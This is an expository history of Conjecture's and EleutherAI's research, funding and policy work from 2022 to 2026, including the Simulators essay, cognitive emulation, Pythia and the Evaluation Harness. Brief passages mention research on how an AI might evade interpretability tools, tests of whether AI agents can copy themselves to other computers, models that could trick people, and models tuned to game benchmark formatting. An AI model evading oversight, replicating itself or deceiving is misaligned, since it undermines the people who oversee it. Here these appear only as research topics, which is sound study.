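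People who favour publication reply that interpretability researchers need critics, most of whom work elsewhere. A result that stays inside a company of 20 people may be wrong, with nobody in a position to notice. Publication also attracts newcomers to the field. The large laboratories employ so many people to improve their models directly that an occasional hint from interpretability probably makes little difference to them; H3, for example, did not displace the transformer.

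Two alignment researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, concluded in April 2023 that the decision to publish should depend on how much a finding helps alignment relative to capabilities, rather than on a general rule. They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Leahy was more pessimistic, arguing in a talk at MIT that March that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks faced serious barriers to making AGI safe and would by default probably do more harm than good.

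Hobbhahn and Chan's answer seems better. A specific trick that makes training cheaper is worth hiding, because others might take a while to find it and could gain a lot from it. A general account of what a model's neurons represent helps a competitor much less, and hiding it deprives every other safety researcher of it. But their rule requires predicting how others will use a result, and Anthropic's researchers probably did not foresee H3 when they described induction heads.

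### Simulators

LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists three early research directions: new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability methods that work at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment. The first produced the essay *Simulators*, probably Conjecture's most influential piece of writing, which a researcher using the name janus posted in September 2022.

Alignment researchers had long imagined a dangerous AI as an agent with a goal, like Leahy's coffee-fetching robot. Janus argued that a model such as GPT-3 does not fit this picture and is more like the laws of physics in an imaginary world. The prompt describes the starting conditions, and the model repeatedly works out what could come next. Characters with goals, which janus called "simulacra", may appear in the resulting text. The model, or "simulator", need not share their goals, and can write both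 sides of an argument between a doctor and a quack.

The argument starts from how pretraining scores a prediction. Suppose that after a certain passage, real text continues with word w with probability q(w), and the model gives that word the probability p(w). The average penalty is

−Σ q(w) log p(w)

This sum is smallest when p equals q for every word, so the model minimises its penalty by outputting the true probabilities. It cannot lower the penalty by making the text easier to predict, because people wrote the training text beforehand. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate prediction of whatever comes next, including the words of people with all kinds of goals, but does not directly reward the model for having a goal of its own.

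If this is right, researchers should ask which characters a prompt calls up and whether any of them would be dangerous, and it makes little sense to ask what the language model itself wants. A faithful simulation of a skilled and malicious person could do harm even though the model has no malice.

The essay presents a way of describing models rather than an experimental result, and it is hard to say what observation would refute it. The description also fits chatbots less well than purely pretrained models. Training with human feedback (RLHF) scores whole answers that the model wrote itself, so the model can raise its score by steering the text, and the argument from the penalty no longer applies. Janus also examined how further training changes a model, and noticed that one of OpenAI's models gave nearly the same answer every time to questions that should have had many different answers.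 Janus attributed this to RLHF, then corrected the claim after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

The idea spread beyond Conjecture. In 2023 Nature published a paper by Murray Shanahan and two EleutherAI researchers that similarly described chatbots as systems that play roles.

### Polytopes and the Refine incubator

Conjecture's interpretability team took a more mathematical approach. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation, and the team proposed a different one. Many networks use units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, a simple network of such units reduces to one linear calculation,

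y = Wx + b

where x is the input, y is the output, and W and b are fixed numbers for that pattern. Each pattern covers a region of possible inputs with flat sides, called a polytope. The team suggested explaining a network through these regions.

The drawback is that there are so many regions. A network with only 100 such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a researcher has to group similar regions together and hope that the groups mean something. The team also worked on sparse autoencoders, which later became a leading interpretability method. Beren Millidge, who joined Conjecture after a postdoc at Oxford, writes in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) that he helped start the boom in sparse autoencoders.

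The third early direction led to Refine, a three-month incubator run by Adam Shimi, a former independent researcher. Shimi thought alignment researchers were pursuing too few ideas, which were also too similar. He looked for people who might develop unusual ones and paid them to try, hoping a few would find something worth funding for longer. Participants published their thinking as blog posts, sometimes on days set aside for writing them. Conjecture ran the programme only once, in the second half of 2022.

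One Refine participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded Orthogonal. Its main plan, QACI, is to give an AI a goal defined entirely in mathematics, roughly to act on the answer that a particular person would have given to a different question. *Orthogonal* expected significant progress within months to years. The plan is unlike most other alignment research, which was the aim of Refine, but that is little evidence of whether it can work.

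### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023 Leahy and Alfour announced a new main direction for the company, "cognitive emulation", or CoEm. Leahy doubted that RLHF could solve alignment. He told TIME that month that developers were putting a smiley-face mask on systems that remained alien underneath, and that an unexpected prompt could make the mask slip. Cognitive emulation was a plan to build systems that would be less alien from the start.

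Longterm Wiki summarises Conjecture's aim as building systems whose limits people can predict, an easier step towards a full solution to alignment. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* quotes Leahy and Alfour as wanting a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They wanted to copy the steps of human reasoning, not the brain's neurons, so that a person could follow the system's reasoning and anticipate how it might go wrong.

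Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts its approach with what it calls the risky default. On the default path, a developer trains one very powerful model as a central brain, fine-tunes it to be as general as possible, adds agents to make it more powerful, and gives it tools and free access to the outside world. Under cognitive emulation, the developer trains language models for narrow, predictable tasks and uses them sparingly as components. The developer automates ordinary work first, then builds systems for harder tasks from parts that already work.

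Suppose a firm wants to check its invoices. On the default path, the firm might give an agent access to its accounts and tell it to find mistakes. With cognitive emulation, one small model reads the amounts from each invoice, ordinary code adds them up, and another component compares the total with the order. If the result is wrong, somebody can check each step to find the one that failed.

Dividing a task into steps does not by itself make the result reliable. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. But engineers can test each step separately and replace some of them with ordinary code, which behaves the same way every time. Leahy also wanted the system to record how it reached a result, so that users could check that record against what it had actually done.

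Such a system would stay within known limits, but it would not refuse to do harm. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports that Leahy drew this distinction in a 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, and conceded that he did not know how to build a system that would protect users from their own harmful requests. He also warned that someone could make a bounded system dangerous again by removing its limits or running it in an open-ended loop.

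The plan had other difficulties. Less of the system would be opaque, but its language-model components still were, and many simple parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. The chess comparison is also of limited help, because strong players rely heavily on intuition and often can't explain how they know a move is good. A faithful copy of human reasoning might therefore be hard to follow too. Conjecture also expected its systems to be worse than the best chatbots at some creative tasks. Buyers would have to accept this in exchange for reliability, while other companies offered them more impressive systems.

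Leahy and Alfour kept most of the technical details to themselves because they believed other developers were racing to build AI as powerful as possible. They published mainly an outline and a set of intuitions. The company's infohazard policy thus covered even the plan it hoped would make AI safer.

### The critique of June 2023

That June, anonymous critics posted a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company recruited heavily from the effective altruism movement. The critics had shown drafts to Conjecture and a few experienced alignment researchers, and they published Conjecture's response with the post. They recommended working at most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture. Conjecture or Leahy had already taken a public position on several of the critics' points, or did so later.

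The critics thought Conjecture's research was poor and its account of cognitive emulation too vague to judge. Conjecture had said in February that it was deliberately leaving out details. That may have been sensible, but it left the company unable to show that the critics were wrong. One commenter, who regarded Leahy as a colleague, largely agreed with the critics about the research and thought only a few posts were as good as expected, including the one on polytopes and another on how an AI might evade interpretability tools. The commenter suggested that the cause might be secrecy, the usual troubles of a start-up, or the difficulty of the subject.

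They also attacked Leahy's character, accusing him of exaggerating his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, contributing to the AI race through EleutherAI, changing his position on releasing models, and presenting Conjecture differently to different people. The same commenter found this unconvincing. Leahy had published his copy's poor test results himself, which weakens the first charge, and had publicly explained why he changed his mind about release. On the AI race, EleutherAI's members had replied that the leading laboratories already had better models. The last charge is harder for outsiders to assess because much depends on what people said in private.

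Critics also complained that Conjecture had hired too fast, before it had promising results. The company had grown from seven people to 20 by February 2024, which Leahy presented as a sign that it had matured. The critics had a point, because even 20 salaries are a serious burden for a firm with little revenue and no settled research direction.

They saw no clear plan for handling conflicts between profit and safety. The founders relied on keeping control and choosing sympathetic investors. This protected the company from its shareholders, but not from the founders' own mistakes or from running out of money.

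Finally, the critics wanted Conjecture to consult other safety groups before it approached politicians. Leahy thought that waiting for general agreement could leave too little time to act. In remarks for the House of Lords in 2023, he proposed making developers liable for damage, limiting the computing power used in a training run, and requiring a tested way to halt powerful systems. Neither side was obviously right, since politicians can easily mistake a small company's views for those of the whole field, but a field that spends years debating its advice may never give any.

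### From cognitive emulation to a product

Conjecture's first commercial product, a speech transcription service called Verbalize, had little to do with its research. Cognitive emulation offered a closer link between research and products, because businesses might pay for automation they could inspect.

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) presented the idea in terms familiar to software engineers. Leahy and Alfour warned that AI, on its current path, was likely to flood people with low-quality content, undermine computer security and end in catastrophe. They proposed building AI the way programmers build other reliable software, with written specifications, separate modules and tests. They treated mathematical guarantees as a speculative possibility for the distant future.

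The practical part was Tactics, a way of programming with language models. A tactic was a small, fairly well-tested method for combining calls to a model that programmers could use much like a built-in feature of a programming language. In *Tactics*, Conjecture promised customers automation they could review at every step, and advertised for new partners. One reader of the roadmap pointed out that hard problems would also require methods people could follow for learning facts and keeping track of them.

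In 2025 Conjecture shifted its focus to a product, and in March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, on his personal website, that the project was ending. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* concludes from the retrospective that a lack of funds and commercial competition had pushed the company away from its safety research. The founders had expected in 2022 that products would pay for research, but by 2025 the company was choosing its work to meet the need for a product.

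Leahy attributed the end of his own company to a shortage of money, which is a more comfortable explanation than a failed research idea, though both may be true. Conjecture never demonstrated that a system built on its plan was safe, and a convincing demonstration might have helped it raise more money. It had also deliberately given up the most powerful models and methods, while its competitors could use any that worked.

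In the same retrospective, Leahy wrote that society had developed technology much faster than the institutions needed to manage it, and that technical progress alone would not be enough. He still thought London had been a good place for the company because it was some distance from San Francisco and its enthusiasm for faster AI.

### ControlAI and the bills to ban superintelligence

Leahy became US Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had already advised the group and had worked with it since at least the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy at Conjecture. In 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and their colleague Chris Scammell had published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that the race to AGI could end in catastrophe.

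By 2026 he no longer proposed a safer way to build very powerful AI. In an interview with the Modern CTO Podcast, he discussed why banning superintelligence might be safer than pretending that anyone understands it. He wanted governments to agree on an international ban and monitor it. He argued that inspectors could do this because advanced AI needs large data centres and chips from a few suppliers. He also thought governments had to act before anybody built superintelligence, because they could not count on regaining control afterwards.

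EleutherAI's 2021 essay had justified release partly by arguing that other people would build such models anyway. Leahy now denied that superintelligence was inevitable in the same way. He argued that engineers and companies can choose to stop, and that governments can make it easier for them to stop together. The two positions are compatible, since it was too late to prevent models like GPT-3 in 2021 and nobody had built a superintelligence by 2026. But Leahy's later position depends on more cooperation than EleutherAI's members had expected from the AI industry.

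In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The British MP Alex Sobel sponsored a similar bill. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), a hostile newsletter article, says TIME reported that ControlAI had written the British bill and consulted on the American one. The article's author had to correct the claim in its headline. The article criticises the sponsors for leaving ControlAI's part out of their press materials, although Sobel thanked the group in the House of Commons. Campaign groups often help draft bills, but it is reasonable to expect sponsors to disclose that help.

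Other former staff returned to technical work. Black joined the British government's AI Security Institute, where he led a study of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on polytopes and sparse autoencoders, helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Millidge co-founded the AI company Zyphra.

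## EleutherAI as a non-profit, and the grants open to independent groups, 2023–2026

In early March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute. It would rely on donations, while Conjecture, which former members had founded, was looking for something to sell. EleutherAI's members had written 28 papers and released ten codebases in the previous 18 months, but many of the core members had since taken jobs or founded organisations of their own. Most of those who remained did their research on top of a forty-hour working week, and the leaders thought few people could keep that up.

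EleutherAI could not pay salaries as a Discord server. Stella Biderman, who was setting up the institute, told The NonProfit Times that a formal organisation could employ people full time and take on longer projects than volunteers could. Shivanshu Purohit, its chief engineer, thought a non-profit was "more on brand" for people who had been giving models away. He also believed that EleutherAI's example had helped researchers at companies persuade their executives to publish, because the group had received good publicity.

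Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner became head of alignment, and Purohit became head of engineering, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The board of directors included Connor Leahy and Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina. Leahy had formally stepped down as a leader of EleutherAI, along with Sid Black.

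EleutherAI said that over twenty of its regular contributors were now doing research full time. The institute probably did not pay them all, although the press took the statement to mean that it would. Two years later its whole annual budget was under $3 million, or less than $150,000 for each of twenty people, with nothing left for computers or administration. Some of the twenty probably had other employers. Biderman herself was a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton when the institute began.

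### From building models to studying them

EleutherAI's founders had trained large models because they could not get access to any. By 2023 several companies and research groups were publishing their own, and EleutherAI decided it could now do the research it had wanted the models for. Its priorities included interpretability, alignment, learning dynamics (how a model changes as it trains) and evaluation (measuring what models can do). Purohit was most excited by "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding out what a model has internally represented as true, whatever it writes in its answers. He expected this to matter most once models could trick people.

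EleutherAI continued to train models. Biderman said at the launch that it would probably go on working with large language models similar to ChatGPT. Later in 2023 it released models for mathematics, modelled on Google's Minerva, which mathematicians outside Google could not use. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman recalled that a dozen academics had come up to thank her when she mentioned the project at a workshop. A model was now worth training if it was useful for some piece of research, even if it was not the largest of its kind, and such models are much cheaper to train.

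### Six donors and the question of independence

The first donors were Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the chip-rental firm Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, who had backed Conjecture the year before. Hugging Face had approached EleutherAI before the talks about a non-profit began, according to LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023), a reprint of a TechCrunch report. Stability gave computing time on machines it rented from Amazon.

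TechCrunch's reporter wondered whether venture-backed companies might influence the institute's research, and cited a study that had found a link between donations and how readily non-profits comment on proposed government rules. Biderman replied that EleutherAI did not develop models at companies' request. She thought having several sponsors made it more independent, and that relying on a single technology company would be far more worrying.

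Her first point was only roughly true of the past. CoreWeave had supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B in return for an open model, though the volunteers had wanted to train one anyway. Her second point is a good answer to the fear that one donor will make demands, because the institute could refuse and still have the other donors. It is weaker when the donors all want the same thing. Hugging Face hosts open models, CoreWeave and Lambda rent out the chips to run them, and Stability was building its business on them. If the institute had concluded that open release was dangerous, it would have disappointed most of its sponsors.

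EleutherAI's members had argued for releasing models when they had no budget, so the money probably didn't change their minds. More likely, companies that profited from open models chose to support people who already believed in them, and groups with other views had to look elsewhere. The effect on the field may be much the same as if the money had changed people's minds.

It is also unclear how involved Stability was in running the institute. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, under EleutherAI's leadership and staff, but does not state his role. The entry is very weak evidence, but if he did hold a formal position, that would be a bigger concern than the donation. Stability was also an unreliable patron, since it had serious money troubles within about a year.

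### The budget and the refused $100 million

By early 2025 the institute's supporters included the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, as well as Hugging Face and Stability. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put its annual budget at under $3 million. OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million just to train GPT-3 in 2020. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have trained its much newer model for about $6 million. Many people found that astonishingly cheap, but it was still about twice EleutherAI's annual budget.

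The available tax information fits that figure. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by a firm that sells bookkeeping to charities, gives annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, and dates the tax authority's recognition of the charity to November 2023. It does not say which year the amounts are for. If both describe the same year and the institute spent what it took in, the assets would have covered

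845,000 / 2,800,000 × 12 ≈ 3.6 months

of spending, or less if some of them were equipment rather than cash.

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, over 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its status as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code. Such a charity has no owners and cannot pay out profits, so an investor cannot buy a stake in it. Biderman declined. The article does not name the man, so outsiders cannot tell how firm the promise was, but investors were putting comparable sums into AI start-ups that had achieved less.

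Charitable foundations were wary too, and often asked Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and took in about $137 million in donations over four years before creating a profit-making arm. The refusal of $100 million is probably Biderman's best answer, although it commits only the people who made it. The law is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because OpenAI was able to build a business under its charity without dissolving it.

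The low budget also made it hard to keep staff. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired some of them at three or four times their pay. As in the volunteer years, the institute was training people whom richer organisations then employed. Salaries had allowed people to stay who could not afford to work for nothing, but did not keep those who could earn far more elsewhere.

### Staff and volunteers in 2026

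In December 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. EleutherAI's *Staff* lists 13 people, including only one of the three original leaders, Biderman. Seven work on language models, data and evaluation, and three work on interpretability and safety under Nora Belrose. Aviya Skowron runs policy and ethics.

In its first years, EleutherAI was proud of how soon beginners were leading projects. Its server is still open to anyone, but the group now says it caters to researchers and asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe.

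Beginners instead have a summer programme, which grew out of a conversation in the server's off-topic channel about how many people arrived eager to help but had no way to start. Members organised the Summer of Open AI Research in August 2025 at short notice and with no budget. They expected about 100 applications, received more than 500, and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, but EleutherAI reported in May 2026 that 99 participants (70%) were still active at the end. That is far better than the collective's reputation for losing volunteers would suggest, although it is easier to stay for one summer than for a project with no end date. The programme produced at least four workshop papers. The organisers expected more people to drop out the second time.

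### The collapse of FTX

EleutherAI sought charitable funding at a difficult time. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had launched a charity called the FTX Future Fund, with AI safety as one of its main causes. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and had committed about $160 million by September. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's whole staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

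Groups that had already received FTX money could also lose it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover its gifts for its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million. Other groups had hired staff or signed leases after being promised grants that would now not be paid. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder of AI safety, paused most of its new commitments in the area while it decided how much more selective to be, since applicants who had counted on FTX would now turn to it for funding.

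The shortage was brief for some groups. Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress, received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022 and $6.9 million in April 2023, five months after the collapse, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The collapse had a lasting effect on the variety of funders. The Future Fund might have become a second funder on Open Philanthropy's scale, and without it most groups depended on Open Philanthropy.

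### Open Philanthropy and its growth

Open Philanthropy awarded EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years for interpretability research by Belrose and others she would hire. That averages about $660,000 a year, or somewhat more than a fifth of the institute's 2025 budget. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, distributes money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

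The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, had earlier turned EleutherAI down. According to one of the people involved, the collective seemed to be doing mostly capabilities research, though the fund would have considered alignment work by the same members. Biderman found Open Philanthropy's process very easy, with about half an hour spent on EleutherAI's existing research and another half hour on what it wanted to do next. Both decisions make sense given their timing, since EleutherAI had moved towards the subjects that safety funders cared about by the time it approached Open Philanthropy.

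Much more funding has since become available. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and that August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, once received $50,000 from Open Philanthropy for work on interpretability. In 2025 it secured commitments of over $30 million from several funders and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI, founded by the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is the nearest comparison for a group that trains fully open models. It spent $145 million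 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*.

| Organisation | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Annual budget, early 2025 | under $3 million |
| Epoch AI | One grant from Coefficient Giving, October 2026 | $22.7 million |
| FAR.AI | Commitments secured during 2025 | over $30 million |
| Allen Institute for AI | Spending in 2024 | $145 million |

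These figures measure different things, and some of the commitments probably cover several years, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. EleutherAI is better known among people who build language models than Epoch AI or FAR.AI, but it has much less money. One reason may be that its datasets and software, which are its most widely used products, help everyone who trains models, including people a safety funder would prefer not to help.

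### How much depends on one funder

The grants that Epoch AI has published show how lopsided the funding can be. Those from Coefficient Giving add up to about $47.8 million between 2022 and October 2026. All the other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so the main funder's share is

47.8 / (47.8 + 2.2) ≈ 96%

This leaves out gifts under $70,000, a grant of unstated size from Schmidt Sciences, and paid work for companies and governments. Even so, Epoch AI's other funding could not have replaced the money from its largest donor.

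The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the better-known alternatives. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and it divides that money in an unusual way. Several advisers each estimate how much good every applicant would do with its first dollars, and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would fall. A program then has the advisers take turns giving a small amount to whichever applicant they think would use it best. An applicant with one enthusiastic supporter can therefore get money even if the other advisers are unimpressed, whereas a committee might have rejected it. Epoch AI received $195,000 from the fund in May 2026 and $451,000 that October. Together, these grants were about a fortieth of the $26.1 million that Coefficient Giving had given it that year by the end of October.

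Beginners and people working alone usually need much less. Open Philanthropy once gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, but it was in transition in 2026, which could delay its payments.

A dominant funder's preferences can decide which work exists. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lukeprog wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. The boundaries were fuzzy, and lukeprog disputed a broader claim about what the foundation would not support. Donors are entitled to such preferences, but the same discussion included a reasonable argument that a funder of this size should say openly what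 it will not pay for, so that others can fill the gap or avoid starting a career in work nobody will support.

Philanthropists also have ties to the AI industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying it aimed to keep the company to its ethical commitments. A group that studies the risks of AI companies' models may therefore avoid corporate donors and still depend on people who own part of such a company.

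### What the money is for

Most grants to small research groups pay for a specified piece of work. EleutherAI's grant supports Belrose's research and people to assist her, so the institute cannot simply spend it on datasets. In September 2024 a group led by Atticus Geiger received a two-year grant of $737,000. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* lists the group's planned work as interpretability research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. FAR.AI's plans for its $30 million are broader and include a governance team, more than 20 fellows a year and three international workshops instead of two. FAR.AI also aims for "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028.

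More than 90% of the money Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI is general support, which leaves a group free to change its plans. The rest paid for computing, a public tracker of data centres and corrections to FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

A company's contract can also restrict a non-profit, as happened with FrontierMath. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop the test and had access to most of the problems. The contract barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with an impressive score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI admitted it should have insisted on being able to tell them.

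Epoch AI now says it will disclose any sponsorship or data-access agreement it makes with a company. It prefers work that it can publish and asks for full editorial control over the results, though it makes exceptions for governments that want advice on sensitive subjects. It charges at least as much as commercial consultants would, so that donations don't subsidise its clients. It invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects its work to matter most if those companies do well.

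### Public money and public computers

Governments have helped EleutherAI mostly by giving it computing time. In 2023 EleutherAI, the Canadian institute Mila and LAION shared a grant of time on US government supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Biderman told the senators that this was the only major grant on the government's largest supercomputer for research to advance AI, and that her colleagues had taught the laboratory's staff how to train language models there. Computing time cannot cover salaries, but it may be worth more than any donation a group with EleutherAI's budget could realistically expect.

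She wanted Congress to spend more on such machines and on the National AI Research Resource, a plan to share computers and data with researchers who have neither. She said no American university had then trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. EleutherAI had trained a model with more than 20 billion parameters on borrowed chips in early 2022.

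Cash grants from governments came later. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, the French government helped to start Current AI, a fund for projects in the public interest. It began with $400 million from France, the Omidyar Network's AI Collaborative and others, with a goal of raising $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). Google and Salesforce were among its core partners. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million each.

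## Alignment research carried out on open models, 2022–2026

In 2021 EleutherAI's members argued that alignment researchers needed large models whose internals they could examine. By 2026 there was enough research on open models to test that argument. Some of this research depended on published weights, and some also needed the training data or the checkpoints. Companies could have done the rest on their own models, and in some cases they did.

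### Pythia, a family of models for studying training

Most families of language models are poorly suited to studying how training works. Developers often change the data or settings between the small model and the large one, so if the large model does something the small one doesn't, its size may not be the reason. They also keep few copies of the weights from during training.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each training run used about 300 billion tokens, and within each version of the Pile, all eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of every model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one at every thousandth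 step. It also published a program that reconstructs the exact text used at any training step.

The 16 models have about 49.5 billion parameters between them, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (4.95 × 10¹⁰) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 8.9 × 10²²

operations, about one and a half times as many as for GPT-NeoX-20B. With the same computing power, which Stability AI supplied, EleutherAI could have trained a single model of nearly 50 billion parameters on the same amount of text. It chose a set of smaller models that scored about as well as Meta's OPT models of similar size.

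Biderman and colleagues used this design to test whether the pronouns in the training text cause a model to associate jobs with one sex. For four of the model sizes, they went back to a checkpoint and repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype, all four retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers than the originals. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, now leaned against the stereotypes. The retrained models predicted ordinary text almost as well as the originals.

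Since nothing else had changed, the pronouns must have caused the difference. Comparing two models trained on different datasets would have left many other possible explanations to rule out. The measurement is less solid than the design, because the test was not intended for this type of model, and results on a second test moved in the same direction but erratically.

Another experiment used the order of the data. Several of the researchers had expected a model to memorise best what it read last. To check, they gave the models the first 32 tokens of every training passage and counted how often a model continued with exactly the next 32. The memorised passages turned out to be spread evenly through training. The number k in each batch of text closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a constant average rate λ:

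P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Putting private text early in the training run therefore doesn't keep a model from memorising it. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting the most sensitive text early, so that the developer notices any memorisation before paying for the rest of the training.

They also found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about frequently mentioned subjects only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, which they could not have learned from the finished weights.

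These experiments needed the training data and checkpoints, but a company has both for its own models and could have run them all without publishing either. Earlier studies of training had mostly used models that their developers kept private, so outsiders could not repeat the work or use the same models to study other questions. Pythia is no longer the only family of this kind. According to Willison's *8 posts tagged “interpretability”*, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in 2025 with its training data, training process and checkpoints.

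This work is relevant to alignment because it shows how changes in pretraining data affect a model's behaviour, which developers need to know if they want to make a model safer by filtering that data. Little of it is alignment research in the narrow sense, since a 12-billion-parameter model from 2023 poses no risk of escaping human control.

### The Evaluation Harness

EleutherAI tested Pythia with its Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs standard tests on almost any language model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a program is harder to write than it sounds.

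A tester can put a multiple-choice question to a model in at least two ways. One is to show only the question and compare the probabilities the model gives to the words of each possible answer. Another is to list the answers as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of the four letters. A person who knew the subject would do about equally well either way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, nearly all with four options.

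| Model | Compares the answers' words | Compares the letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Mistral 7B beats Falcon 7B by 10 points when models are scored on the words of the answers, and by more than 46 when they are scored on the letters. On an easier set of questions, GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% with the words and 26.5% with the letters, close to guessing. It could evidently identify many of the correct answers but could not handle the letter format. Biderman and colleagues write that if the GPT-3 paper had made letters the standard, they might have decided that the Pile was garbage and wasted much work and computing time on the wrong problem.

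Developers often don't say which format they used, and they copy one another's published scores without running the tests again. The Harness fixes a default format for each test and records any change in a file that other people can reuse. It also prints an estimate of the error. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so if a model solves half of them, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) ≈ 0.039

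or about four percentage points. A lead of three points on HumanEval may mean nothing.

EleutherAI reports in *lm-eval*, its description of the Harness, that hundreds of papers have used the program, that dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally, and that Hugging Face used it for the Open LLM Leaderboard. NVIDIA's *lm-evaluation-harness* supports the claim about NVIDIA, since it lists versions of the tests that the company's research team uses. NVIDIA also packages the Harness for users of its evaluation software. Contributors to the May 2026 version gave affiliations including Mistral AI, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*).

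The leaderboard's use of a common standard also had a drawback. Some people fine-tuned their models to match the exact punctuation that a particular version of the Harness put between question and answer, which raised their scores without improving the models.

Most large companies have probably written their own testing programs, but a private program would not have set the format that others use, because nobody outside the company could check its code. The Harness also works best on models with open weights, because standard tests need probabilities that many commercial interfaces don't provide. If a developer never releases a model, the only scores for it are the developer's own.

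### How a sparse autoencoder works

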